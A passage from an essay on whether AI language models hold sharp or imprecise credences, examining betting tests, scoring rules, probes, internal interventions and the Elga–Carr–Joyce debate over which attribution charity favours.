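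This complicates the earlier suggestion that an interpreter could uncover a stored credence of 0.27 by watching how the AI bets after a test. The interpreter works backwards from those bets by assuming that the AI updated by Bayes' rule. If the AI instead moved to 0.60 by some rule of thumb, it might have started from 0.27, 0.20 or no particular number. An interpreter who favours an imprecise credence has the same problem, because the standard way to update a credal set also uses Bayes' rule.

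A model's choices can be predictable without expressing a fixed quantity. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as two drugs that differed in effectiveness, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. They estimated how much weight each model put on each feature, and these weights predicted 80.4 per cent of its new choices. The feature that the model named as most important was the one with the greatest estimated influence only 61.0 per cent of the time. In a set of cases where the two differed, removing the feature with the greatest estimated influence changed the model's choice 59 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for removing the feature the model had named.

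Freedman and Toni describe the pattern behind these choices as "probabilistic and local". It appears reliably in one kind of decision, but a model may choose differently on the same problem when the features are reordered or when it answers again. Their weights are closer to desires than to credences, so the study doesn't bear directly on whether credences are sharp, but it does affect how an interpreter infers them. The bets on H reveal a credence only if the AI values points in the same way throughout, and these results suggest that a model's priorities can be steady enough to predict most choices yet still shift between versions of a problem. An exact credence calculated from such choices would be more precise than the priorities it depends on.

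### Asking about a statement and its negation

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. For each label, they asked for the probability that it was correct and, separately, the probability that it was not, instead of collecting bets. The two probabilities should add up to 1. If both were lower probabilities from a credal set, they would add up to less than 1, and the shortfall would equal the width of the interval for that label.

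One method produced a large shortfall. It measured the probability that Qwen3.8-27B gave to "yes" as its next word, for a statement and for its negation. On average, the two probabilities added up to only 0.74 instead of 1. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model rejected both the statement and its negation. This resembles an AI with a credence interval about 0.26 wide that declines to bet either way.

A bias towards answering "no" is a simpler explanation than that interpretation, which doesn't fit the model's stated probabilities. These added up to about 1.05, while the next-word probabilities fell 0.26 short of 1. If the stated probabilities were upper probabilities and the next-word ones were lower probabilities, the excess and the shortfall would be equal, because each would be the width of the same interval. The next-word shortfall should also have been smaller where the model was confident,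 because an interval whose values are all close to 1 can't be wide, but it wasn't.

The study's other system was Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. Its two answers added up to 1.05 on average, and they missed 1 by about five times as much as the variation between repeated calls would explain. The discrepancy was largest where the model was uncertain, which looks more like an imprecise credence than noise, with Jev reporting upper probabilities. But its probabilities for the three labels averaged 0.38 each. If the average interval was 0.05 wide, the lower probabilities averaged about 0.33. Any two labels then had at least 0.65 between them, leaving at most 0.35 for the third, which is less than 0.38. No credal set fits all of these figures, so Jev seems to have a tendency to say "yes" that is separate from any imprecision in its credences.

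### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combines choices on both sides of an event with control over the model's earlier reasoning. Researchers could run an experiment that does both with existing methods. They would start with pairs of cases for which a model states about the same probability but has different kinds of evidence. For example, they could pair a Werewolf player on the first day, whose chance of being a werewolf is 1/3, with a player later in another game whose chance the model also puts at about 1/3 after conflicting accusations.

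For each case, the model would reason without naming a number. The researchers would save that text, make copies, and offer each copy one choice between lottery tickets and a bet on or against the event, with the same prize for every option. In both games, a sharp AI with a credence of 1/3 would give up at most 33 tickets out of 100 for the bet on the event and 66 for the bet against it. An AI whose credence was exactly 1/3 on the first day but ranged from 0.20 to 0.50 in the later game would have the same limits on the first day, but limits of 20 and 50 in the later game under the cautious rule. General reluctance to trade would lower the limits in both games, so the researchers would look for a difference between the games.

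The researchers could then compare three statistical models on choices not used to fit them. One would give each case a single credence, another would give each piece of reasoning its own credence, and the third would give each case a lower and an upper probability. The third model needs bets on both sides, because without them the second probability would have no choices to explain. The models should use the thresholds stated in the instructions rather than estimate one for each prompt, because an adjustable threshold could absorb the gap between the lower and upper probabilities.

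The experiment would also need a system known to have something like an imprecise credence, to show that the method can detect one. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a candidate, a system that adds several small sets of trained weights, called adapters, to one fixed language model. Each adapted version of the model gives its own probabilities, and together these determine a credal set. The system commits to an answer only if no probability function in the set could favour another answer, and otherwise returns all the answers that remain possible. If this system chose between bets by the same rule and the analysis still found a single sharp credence, a similar result for an ordinary model would be very weak evidence that its credence is sharp.

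The number of trials is manageable. Suppose a model is offered two swaps, one of which any sharp AI should accept, and refuses both in 9 per cent of cases with known odds. Researchers would need about 460 pairs of offers with known odds and 460 with conflicting evidence to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 15 per cent when the evidence conflicts, at the 5 per cent significance level. Each pair should follow a different piece of reasoning, since offers that share their reasoning are not independent. Smolin and Wilder already used 500 cases in each subject area.

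The researchers should also run a version without the reasoning step, to check whether the reasoning itself turned an open question into a number.

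## Evidence from self-reports and internal states

An AI with an imprecise credence can always bet as if its credence were sharp, so its choices may never reveal the imprecision. An interpreter can also ask the AI how confident it is, or examine the computations behind its answers.

### Scoring a single number

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on the forecast and on what happens. Under the Brier score, a forecast of x for H costs (1 − x)² if H is true and x² if H is false. A forecaster with a sharp credence p then expects a penalty of

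p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when x = p and positive otherwise, so a forecaster who wants the smallest expected penalty gets it by reporting their actual credence. A rule is strictly proper if reporting any other number always gives a larger expected penalty. Some natural-looking rules aren't strictly proper. For example, if the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the truth (1 − x or x), a forecaster with a credence of 0.27 would do best to report 0.

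A forecast made under a strictly proper scoring rule doesn't show whether the forecaster's credence is sharp. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) works out what a forecaster with a credal set would report. Under E-admissibility, it may report any value in the set but none outside it. Under worst-case maximisation and the Brier score, it reports 0.50 if that lies between the ends of the set, and otherwise the end nearest to 0.50. A forecast of 0.50 is the safe choice because it receives a Brier penalty of exactly 0.25 whatever happens. An AI with a credal set from 0.25 to 0.60 would therefore give the same report as an AI with a sharp credence of 0.50.

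A second scoring rule could distinguish these two AIs. Schervish and colleagues describe one that penalizes a forecast x by 1 − 3x² + 2x³ if H is true and by 2x³ if H is false. It is also strictly proper, so the sharp AI would still report 0.50. The AI with the credal set would move to about 0.58, the safe forecast under this rule.

The test works only if the AI cares about its score. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that language models can't receive payments, and that it is unclear whether they would care about money if they could. A developer can instead use the score to train a model, but then the model learns to produce numbers that score well, which it might do without having credences.

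### Scoring a range

An interpreter who suspects that an AI's credence is imprecise might ask the AI for a range of probabilities and score the range. But in 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for forecasts of lower and upper probabilities.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a related result. If a scoring rule ensures that an honest report does at least as well as any other on every probability function in the forecaster's credal set, the rule must give every forecast the same score. Suppose an AI's credal set for H runs from 0 to 1. The set includes certainty that H is true and certainty that H is false, so the report "0 to 1" must score at least as well as every other report in both cases. But an AI with a sharp credence of 0.27 could also report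 "0 to 1". For this AI's honest report to do at least as well, "0.27" must score exactly the same as "0 to 1", whether H is true or false. The same reasoning applies to other ranges.

In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the 2012 theorem to argue that we can't keep both of two claims held by the philosopher Jim Joyce: that accuracy makes credences rational, and that sets of probability functions represent belief. Even if they are right, an AI could still have an imprecise credence, but no ordinary score gives it a reason to disclose that credence to an interpreter.

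Singh and colleagues try to avoid the problem by adding a decision-maker who will act on the forecast. The decision-maker needs a method for turning a range into a decision, such as averaging its ends or preparing for the worst case. If the forecaster knows which method the decision-maker will use, it can apply that method to its own credal set and rank the reports it might make. The decision-maker pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of whatever the decision earns.

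The forecaster now never loses by reporting honestly, but other reports can earn the same reward. For example, if the decision-maker uses the midpoint of the reported range, "0.25 to 0.60", "0.40 to 0.45" and "0.425" all lead to the same decision and the same reward.

The decision-maker therefore picks the method at random after receiving the report, and reveals only the odds in advance. For example, it might draw a weight w between 0 and 1 and act on the probability

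w × lower end + (1 − w) × upper end.

Suppose every value of w is equally likely and the Brier score measures how well the decision turns out. If the report misses the lower end of the forecaster's set by d and the upper end by e, the forecaster's expected penalty rises by (d² + de + e²)/3, which is zero only when both ends are right. An AI with a set from 0.25 to 0.60 that reports "0.425" adds about 0.01 to its expected penalty. Singh and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind is strictly proper if every weighting has some chance of coming up and every probability has a single best decision. In practice, a decision-maker with only a few options would often make the same decision for two similar ranges, so both would receive the same penalty.

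The larger difficulty is that the forecaster has to judge its reports by the weighting that the decision-maker draws. An AI that instead judged them by the worst expected penalty under any probability function in its set would report "0.50", just as it would under the ordinary Brier score. As with bets, the interpreter therefore needs to know how the AI chooses before inferring its beliefs from its report. The method also can't distinguish a set containing only 0.25 and 0.90 from the whole interval between them.

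### Trusting what the AI reports

An AI's answer of "27 per cent" to a request for a probability is poor evidence of a sharp credence, because an AI with a credal set can answer with any number from the set. An answer of "between 25 and 60 per cent" is somewhat better evidence of imprecision if the AI was free to give a single number. But an AI that has a sharp credence and doesn't know what it is might give the same answer, and so might a model that has learned to imitate careful forecasters.

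How researchers obtained the range also matters. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* mentions work by Yang and colleagues (2026) that prompts models for lower and upper probabilities, and also constructs intervals from several separate predictions. An interval built from separate predictions may only show that the model's answers vary. A model's written reasoning is no more reliable as evidence, since Chalmers warns that it often misrepresents the internal processes it seems to describe and leaves much out.

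The interpreter can check a stated probability range against how many lottery tickets the AI will give up for a bet on H and for a bet against it. Smolin and Wilder found that single stated probabilities predict the strongest models' decisions well, but they did not test ranges this way.

### From computations to credences

Chalmers calls for "propositional interpretability", explaining an AI's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as a credence in H. His interpreter starts from computational facts, whereas Lewis's started from the physical facts about Karl. The computational facts cover a network's structure, weights, internal activity, inputs, outputs and history, and the interpreter also uses relevant facts about its environment. The long-term goal is a thought log, a running record of the AI's most important attitudes. One of his sample entries gives a credence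 of 0.8 that a certain chess move will win the game.

An entry like that holds only one number. Anyone who used the format for an AI with a credal set from 0.25 to 0.60 would have to invent a sharp credence or leave the entry blank. But Chalmers allows researchers to define new kinds of attitude that suit AI systems better than our everyday ones, and a credence with lower and upper bounds could be one.

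An interpreter also needs a way to tell whether an internal state counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a state can meet to varying degrees. The last column of the table adds what each standard would have to mean for an imprecise credence.

| Standard | What it requires | For an imprecise credence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state matches the truth where we expect the model to know it. Credences should do well on a strictly proper score. | A range has no ordinary score of this kind. |
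| Coherence | The state obeys the rules of logic or probability, survives rewording and extends to combinations such as "A and B". | The lower probabilities of H and not-H may sum to less than 1. |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works in every subject area. | It must work for the spread as well as the centre. |
| Use | The state helps to determine what the model does. | The spread must make a difference of its own. |

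The coherence standard could lead researchers to reject the right state. For example, a researcher might decode lower probabilities of 0.25 for H and 0.40 for not-H, and conclude that they can't be credences because they sum to 0.65 instead of 1. This would discard the evidence of imprecision. A better check is whether the lower probability of H and the upper probability of not-H sum to 1.

### What a probe can find

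A typical probe, trained to tell true claims from false ones, multiplies each element of an AI's internal activity by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. It is designed to output a single number for any input, so if it outputs 0.425 for H, the AI might have either a sharp credence of 0.425 or a credal set from 0.25 to 0.60.

Giving the probe two outputs doesn't solve the problem if researchers train it only on whether claims are true or false. Suppose an AI has wide credal sets for some claims and narrow ones for others, all centred on 0.425, and 42.5 per cent of the claims in each group are true. A probe that didn't detect the width would predict the truth as well as one that did, so training wouldn't favour detecting it. Researchers could train 20 probes on different samples and look at the spread of their outputs, but that spread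 would be another candidate set, reflecting the researchers' own uncertainty about which probe is best.

Probes can also pick up the wrong feature. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on claims such as "Paris is the capital of France", with no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added claims such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had learned to detect something that coincided with truth in the original data. In the Werewolf cases, conflicting accusations come late in a game, so a probe for width might similarly detect the transcript's length and seem to have found imprecision.

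### Altering the spread

Researchers can learn more by changing an internal state than by decoding it. Chalmers describes work by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained to play the board game Othello. A probe could decode from the network's activity which squares held black tiles. If researchers change the activity corresponding to a black tile on one square to correspond to a white tile, the network makes moves that suit a white tile there. This is good evidence that the network uses that activity to keep track of the board.

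A similar experiment could test for an imprecise credence. Researchers would look for one internal variable that tracks the centre of the AI's range for H and another that tracks its spread. The spread should grow when the evidence about H conflicts, even if the centre stays put. They would then alter each variable in turn and see how many of its 100 tickets the AI would give up for each bet. If the AI follows the cautious rule, these are the expected results:

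| Change | Credal set for H | Tickets for a bet on H | Tickets for a bet against H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 to 0.60 | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| Narrow the spread | 0.35 to 0.50 | 35 | 50 | 85 |
| Raise the centre | 0.35 to 0.70 | 35 | 30 | 65 |

Narrowing the spread of an imprecise credence makes a bet on the claim and a bet against it both more attractive. Raising the centre makes the bet on the claim more attractive and the bet against it less attractive. A change in a sharp credence can produce only the second effect.

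Changes to other variables could also produce the first effect. If researchers reduced a general reluctance to trade, both limits would rise, but so would the limits for bets with known odds, which narrowing the spread for H should not affect. A variable that controlled how cautious the AI is would be harder to rule out, because changing it would not affect bets with known odds either. However, it should affect bets on everything the AI has an imprecise credence in, whereas changing the spread for H should affect only bets on H and related propositions.

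A variable that grows with conflicting evidence wouldn't by itself show that an AI's credence is imprecise, because a sharp AI might also record how good its evidence is to determine how far to change its mind later. Altering that record should change how a sharp AI learns but not how it bets when there is nothing more to learn. If the bets do change, the experiment would show that a range of probabilities affects the AI's choices, which a single number can't explain on its own. Carr could still describe the AI as having a sharp credence in H and a more complicated decision rule.

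Interventions can also mislead. Chalmers discusses experiments in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model gave some appropriate advice, such as flying to Rome to see the tower, but didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome. An edit to the spread might likewise change only the answer to one wording of a bet, so researchers would need to see the effect across different wordings and kinds of choices. If the AI always bets with one member of its credal set, altering the spread may have no effect even though the AI's credence is imprecise.

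### The argument from token probabilities

A language model outputs a single, exact probability function over the next token, but this doesn't necessarily mean that its credences are sharp.

One reply, from Keeling and Street, is that these probabilities belong to tokens and not to propositions. But the argument would fail even if we could read off exactly how likely the model is to give each answer. Suppose a model has a 0.99 probability of declining the bet on H at r = 2, and the same probability of declining the even-money bet against H. Both probabilities are exact, yet these are the two refusals that earlier counted against a sharp credence. Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to act in a certain way, and an agent with an imprecise credence can have exact probabilities of acting.

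A program can store an imprecise credence as two exact numbers, such as 0.25 and 0.60, so the fact that every quantity inside a computer is exact doesn't settle whether an AI's credence is precise. *Credal Large Language Models* describes how one system builds a credal set from several adapted models. If the system instead averaged the models' probabilities, someone who saw only an average of 0.425 for H couldn't tell whether two models had given 0.25 and 0.60 or had both given 0.425.

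Herrmann and Levinstein criticise a similar inference by sceptics who say that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next token. We can know what a system does, or was trained to do, without knowing how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, yet we track the truth about many things. Similarly, the form of a model's output doesn't settle whether the states that produce it are sharp, imprecise or not beliefs at all.

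### When internal facts can overrule behaviour

Suppose an AI refuses swaps on both sides of H, and researchers find that it has a single stable internal value of 0.40 for H. This value drives its other reasoning about H, while a separate mechanism makes it turn down unfamiliar bets. These findings would suggest that the AI has a sharp credence and a reluctance to bet, even though its choices made its credence look imprecise.

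Whether internal evidence can override the AI's choices depends on what a credence is. Keeling and Street distinguish mentalists, who take credences to be real psychological states that help to cause behaviour, from behaviourists, who take them to be formal constructs derived from an agent's preferences. A mentalist can say that the choices were misleading and that the AI's credence is 0.40, but a behaviourist can't, because on that view there is no separate credence behind the choices. If the AI's preferences really don't fit any sharp function, then for a behaviourist the mechanism that produces them makes no difference to its credence.

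Even for a mentalist, an internal state that looks like a credence may not be one. Suppose an AI stores the values 0.25 and 0.60 for H and updates both as evidence comes in, but always bets according to a third value, which starts at 0.30 and obeys Bayes' rule. If a state's content depends on how the system uses it, the AI has a sharp credence of 0.30, because the stored pair doesn't affect its bets. Herrmann and Levinstein's use standard supports the same verdict. If content depends on the information a state carries, the pair has a better claim to be the AI's credence, since it tracks the evidence about H. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither kind of theory is complete. Information-based theories seem to work well for perception, while use-based theories handle abstract concepts better.

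Interpretationists disagree about internal evidence. Davidson's version excludes it, because his interpreter may consult only behaviour. On Lewis's version, an interpretation should also fit internal facts about the AI, including the single value of 0.40 and the mechanism that turns down bets. These facts don't automatically outweigh the AI's choices, and the interpreter still has to decide which attribution makes the best sense of the AI as a whole.

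## Whether charity favours a sharp or an imprecise reading

If an AI with an imprecise credence always bets as though its credence were sharp, no further bet will reveal the imprecision. An interpretationist then has to turn to charity, the rule of preferring attributions that make the system reasonable. Which attribution is more charitable depends on what a reasonable agent would believe given the AI's evidence about H, and philosophers disagree about that.

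### Evidence that does not support a number

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, defends sharp credences, but he begins with examples that make the opposite view attractive. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83 per cent of several thousand tosses, your credence in heads on the next toss should be very close to 0.83. Your credence that the number of people born in 1984 was even should clearly be near 0.5, even though you have almost no evidence. Now suppose a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing seems to favour a credence of 0.54 that the next object will be toothpaste over one of 0.18 or 0.91, and the case has no obvious symmetry to use instead.

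The question about births shows that a precise credence can be reasonable even when evidence is lacking. The bag is a problem because the evidence about it is unspecific. Levi and Joyce hold that unspecific or ambiguous evidence can call for an imprecise credence. On Joyce's view, the spread of values in the credal set should reflect how indefinite the evidence is.

Joyce argues for this with a coin from a factory that can give coins any bias. If you treat every bias as equally likely, your credence that the coin will land heads fewer than 17 times in 100 tosses must be 17/101, or about 0.168. This is 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die, so you would have to prefer a $100 bet on fewer than 17 heads to a $100 bet on rolling a one. Joyce doubts that you know enough about the coin to call preferring the die bet a clear mistake. Carr (2019) quotes this argument and then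 criticises it in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*.

Treating possibilities as equally likely can also give conflicting answers. Chandler makes this point in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* about any quantity X and its inverse, 1/X. Suppose an AI knows only that a car is travelling at between 30 and 60 miles per hour, and so takes between one and two minutes to cover a mile. If the AI spreads its credence evenly over the speeds, it gives a probability of 1/3 to a speed below 40. If it spreads its credence evenly over the times, it gives the same proposition a probability of 1/2, because a car doing 40 takes a minute and a half per mile. An AI whose credal set includes every distribution over the range doesn't have to favour either description.

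The forum essay *Should you go with your best guess?* restates the case for imprecision using the practical question of whether a pause in AI development would make an existential catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might come too early to be useful and restrain only the more careful developers. Someone who has thought hard about this may be unable to say whether a pause is more likely to help or to harm, and yet not think the two equally likely. If forced to guess, they might say it would help, but the essay denies that they have to believe their guess. They could also remain undecided after getting slightly more evidence in favour, such as a rise from 34,000 to 40,000 signatures on a letter calling for a pause.

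By "beliefs" the essay means the judgements of plausibility that we feed into our decisions, not just any probability function that merely rationalises someone's behaviour. An interpretationist can't accept that distinction as it stands, since for them a system's beliefs are whatever best makes sense of its conduct. But they can still accept the norm. If unspecific evidence makes suspended judgement reasonable, then attributing an imprecise credence to an AI with such evidence makes the AI look more reasonable.

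### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument for sharpness uses two bets, one against H and one on H. With either bet, you gain $15 if you win and lose $10 if you lose. You decide about the bet against H first, then immediately about the bet on H. You know in advance that you'll be offered both, your opinion about H won't change in between, and you care only about money, valuing each dollar equally.

For an agent with a sharp credence p in H, the bet against H is worth 15 − 25p dollars and the bet on H is worth 25p − 10. The first amount is positive when p is below 0.60 and the second when p is above 0.40, so at least one bet is favourable at every sharp credence. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. An AI with a credal set from 0.25 to 0.90 that applies the cautious rule to each bet separately declines both and gives up the $5. Refusing both bets served earlier as a behavioural test for imprecision,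 but Elga claims that no perfectly rational agent would do so.

Elga then asks which decision rule a defender of imprecise credences could adopt. Permissive rules such as Levi's allow an agent to decline both bets, which he finds absurd. A strict rule might require the AI to bet according to the midpoint of its range, 0.575. It would then set a price of exactly $57.50 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. But if the evidence is too unspecific to support a credence of exactly 0.575, it is odd that the same evidence should support a price of exactly $57.50.

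The midpoint rule can also lead an AI into a sure loss. Suppose exactly one of three tickets will pay $1, and the AI's credence in each ticket runs from 0 to 1. Under the rule, the AI values each ticket at 50 cents, so if someone sells it the tickets one at a time, it may pay $1.50 for a guaranteed $1. Elga had written that the rule makes agents bet as if their credences were sharp, but in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) he credits Sarah Moss with showing that it doesn't always, which makes the rule even less attractive.

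The remaining rules make the second decision depend on the first. Under one of them, when the AI declines the bet against H, it removes from its credal set every function on which declining was the wrong choice. The set narrows to credences in H between 0.60 and 0.90, and the AI then accepts the bet on H. But its own refusal is not evidence about H. By the same rule, someone who put on a rain poncho would have to become more confident that it was going to rain.

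Another proposal leaves the AI's beliefs unchanged and has it plan to accept the bet on H if it declines the bet against H. A similar one treats each refusal as rational but refusing both bets as irrational. Elga's objection to both proposals is that the bet on H has the same consequences whether or not the agent has already turned down the other bet. An agent who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

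Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't give the interpreter a particular number. He says explicitly that rationality might permit several different sharp credences on the same evidence.

### Replies to the two bets

Levi accepts the result that Elga finds absurd, because he thinks requiring an agent to use the same function for both decisions would make probability judgments too rigid. Elga admits he has no further argument against this view. He can only ask readers to imagine an agent turning down both bets and to agree that it has made a mistake.

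Chandler points out that an agent who knows both bets are coming shouldn't value the first in isolation. Suppose the AI with a credal set from 0.25 to 0.90 uses worst-case maximisation and expects to keep doing so. If it has accepted the bet against H, it will also accept the bet on H, because the two together guarantee $5, while the first alone may be worth as little as 15 − 25 × 0.90 = −$7.50. If it has declined the bet against H, it will also decline the bet on H, which may be worth as little as 25 × 0.25 − 10 = −$3.75. Its first decision is therefore a choice between $5 and nothing, so it accepts both bets.

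Chandler proves that an agent using this rule always accepts at least one of Elga's bets, provided it knows its own credal set, knows that the set won't change, remembers its first decision and expects to choose rationally. He also proves that E-admissibility and maximality don't guarantee this. Elga has conceded that his argument doesn't work against worst-case maximisation, but he adds that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. In the earlier case of the painted coin, for instance, the AI would pay up to a quarter of a point not to see which statement was facing up before deciding whether to accept a single bet on heads.

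In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) likewise argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an imprecise agent can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

Given these replies, the two bets are a problem for some combinations of credal set and decision rule, but they don't make every imprecise credence irrational. Someone who finds it unreasonable to refuse both bets can reject Levi's rule. For the interpreter, Chandler's reply also means that a reasonable AI may accept both bets whether its credence is a sharp 0.50 or runs from 0.25 to 0.90.

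### Unsure what to believe

Carr attacks the argument from evidence directly. The edges of a credal set can seem as arbitrary as a sharp credence, as Maher's urn showed, and Carr objects that defenders of imprecise credences had rejected sharp ones for being arbitrary.

She considers several replies a defender of imprecise credences could make. One is that the evidence permits many different ranges, but a defender of sharp credences could equally say that it permits many different numbers. Another is to require the full range from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chances are unknown. But we hardly ever know the chances of anything, so this would make nearly all our uncertain beliefs equally uninformative, and surely we can be more confident in some hypotheses than in others without knowing any chances.

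Carr thinks the best response is to give some functions in the set more weight than others, much as Lyon's fuzzy credal set does. But if the weights measure how well each function fits the evidence, an ideally rational agent's credences about which credences the evidence supports already measure the same thing. The weighted set is then a complicated way of describing an agent with sharp credences.

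Carr proposes that unclear evidence calls for uncertainty about what to believe. Faced with the bag, an AI could have a credence of 0.30 that the next object is toothpaste and also doubt that 0.30 is the rational credence. Similarly, an agent could have a credence of 17/101 that there will be fewer than 17 heads without thinking it a clear mistake to bet on the die, because the agent isn't sure which credence is rational. An exact credence describes the agent's psychology, as an exact degree of pain would, and doesn't imply any special knowledge of the coin.

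She adds that even if the evidence leaves it indeterminate which credence is rational, it doesn't follow that the credence itself should be indeterminate. Suppose I promise you £100 if you wear neon yellow trousers to your lecture, and you turn up in trousers that are borderline neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether I owe you £100, but I am not obliged to pay you in some indeterminate way.

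*Should you go with your best guess?* replies, much as Bowen does, that a credal set is still less arbitrary than a sharp credence. It adds that there is often no privileged way to weight the functions in a set. This is also a problem for Carr's proposal. If the bag doesn't support 0.30 over 0.35 as a credence in toothpaste, it hardly supports an exact credence that 0.30 is the rational one. Carr accepts that an agent may be uncertain at this higher level as well, and says her view shouldn't try to identify the right credence.

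Carr's argument answers the complaint that a sharp credence claims too much knowledge. But she defends only the view that sharp credences are always permissible, while Elga says that rationality requires them. If Carr is right, charity favours neither a sharp nor an imprecise credence.

### The same choices under different norms

The AI from the earlier example has two equally reliable forecasts for H, 0.25 and 0.90, and knows that both of Elga's bets are coming. The table gives the most charitable readings of what it might do.

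| The AI's choices | If conflicting evidence calls for imprecision | If rationality requires a sharp credence |
|---|---|---|
| Declines both bets | A credal set from 0.25 to 0.90 and Levi's rule | A sharp credence and a dislike of betting, or a mistake |
| Accepts only the bet on H | The same set and E-admissibility alone | A sharp credence above 0.60 |
| Accepts both bets | The same set and worst-case maximisation | A sharp credence from 0.40 to 0.60 |

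In the first row, charity may lead the interpreter to revise the desires they attribute to the AI. At a credence of 0.50, each bet is worth $2.50. If the AI dislikes betting enough to pay $3 to avoid each bet, it is rational to refuse both. An interpreter who accepts Elga's norm can therefore still treat the AI as rational, with a sharp credence, if they drop the assumption that it cares only about money. Offering the AI favourable bets with known odds would again test that explanation.

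The other two rows are harder to settle with more bets, because each AI does something that an AI with a sharp credence would also do. The reading of these rows depends largely on which norm for credences the interpreter accepts. An interpreter who agrees with Joyce will say that a sharp credence above 0.60 would be an unreasonable response to the forecasts, and one who agrees with Elga will say that an imprecise credence would be unreasonable whatever the forecasts were.

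### Whose evidence is sparse

The AI may have little evidence about H and, separately, the interpreter may have little evidence about the AI.

Suppose first that H is the claim that the next object out of the stranger's bag will be toothpaste. The AI has very little evidence about H, since it knows only what the first three objects were. But the interpreter has seen thousands of the AI's choices, including bets on both sides of H. All of these choices fit a credence of 0.30, and they also fit a credal set from 0.25 to 0.60 from which the AI always picks 0.30 when it has to act. If Levi and Joyce are right about unspecific evidence, a sharp credence would be unwarranted, so charity gives some reason to attribute the imprecise one.

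Suppose H is the claim that a biased coin will land heads on its next toss, and the AI has seen 10,000 earlier tosses, of which 2,700 landed heads. The interpreter has seen the AI make only two choices, accepting at r = 4 and declining at r = 2. Those choices fit every sharp credence from 0.20 to about 0.33, but charity gives no reason to treat that range as the AI's credal set. Levi and Joyce would agree with Elga that the AI's credence should be close to 0.27, and an AI that treated 0.20 and 0.33 as equally permissible would be ignoring most of what it had seen. If the interpreter knows about the tosses, charity narrows the candidate set to values near 0.27.

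Levi accused Bayesians of conflating these two situations. Carr makes a related observation about Walley, who usually interprets a credal set so that its width can depend partly on how much an observer has learned. As Carr says, nobody is obliged to have beliefs about which other people have incomplete information. A norm about how to respond to evidence therefore can't explain that kind of imprecision.

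To use charity, the interpreter needs to know what evidence the AI has, which may be difficult with a language model. A prompt might contain only two sentences about H while the model's training data contained thousands of relevant pages, so the model's evidence may be less sparse than it looks to the interpreter.

Hajek and Smithson (2011), in *Rationality and Indeterminate Probabilities*, argue for imprecision in a way that doesn't depend on the AI's evidence about H. They assume a version of interpretationism on which an agent's mental state is the set of probability and utility functions that best rationalise its behavioural dispositions. If that set contains several probability functions, the agent's credal state is indeterminate. This could be true even of the AI that has seen 10,000 tosses, if its dispositions fit 0.270 and 0.271 equally well. But the argument concerns all of the AI's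 dispositions, including untested ones, so two observed choices are far too few to support that conclusion. Carr finds the argument compelling, but notes that it has no bearing on whether evidence ever requires an imprecise credence.

### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

In the bag case, the imprecise reading needs a credal set, a decision rule and a habit of picking 0.30, whereas the sharp reading needs only 0.30 and the rule of maximising expected utility. Carr considers what follows if rational agents must always act as though their credences were sharp. On an interpretationist view, she says, imprecise credences that don't help to explain or rationalise behaviour are "a pointless complication".

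Preferring the simpler account is different from preferring the one that makes the AI more reasonable. A sharp credence takes fewer numbers to write down, but that doesn't make it a better response to the bag. Simplicity is a general standard for choosing between theories, and some versions of interpretationism include it as a separate requirement. An interpreter who uses it should say so, particularly when charity favours the other reading, as it does here if Joyce is right.

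Which reading charity favours depends on what an interpretation has to make sense of. If it only has to make sense of the AI's choices, the extra functions in the credal set are unnecessary and the interpreter should drop them. If it also has to make the AI's beliefs a sensible response to its evidence, and Joyce's norm is correct, the extra functions are useful. They would also help explain the AI's answers if, when free to say anything, it consistently said it had no view on whether toothpaste was more likely than drawing one of 40 winning tickets out of 100. A sharp credence of 0.30 doesn't explain that answer without a further assumption, such as that the AI doesn't know its own credence.

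Carr's own account isn't obviously simpler than a credal set either. It attributes to the AI both a credence in H and a set of credences about which credence in H is rational. She would say that an ideally rational agent has those further credences anyway. An interpreter can't assume that an actual AI has them, and would need some evidence that it does.

Simplicity also isn't a basis for choosing a number. If 0.301 and 0.302 fit the AI's dispositions equally well, neither is a simpler hypothesis. A preference for simple theories might justify using a sharp function to describe the AI, but it wouldn't make either number the AI's credence, so the no-fact reading would still be possible.

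### Ideal norms and trained systems

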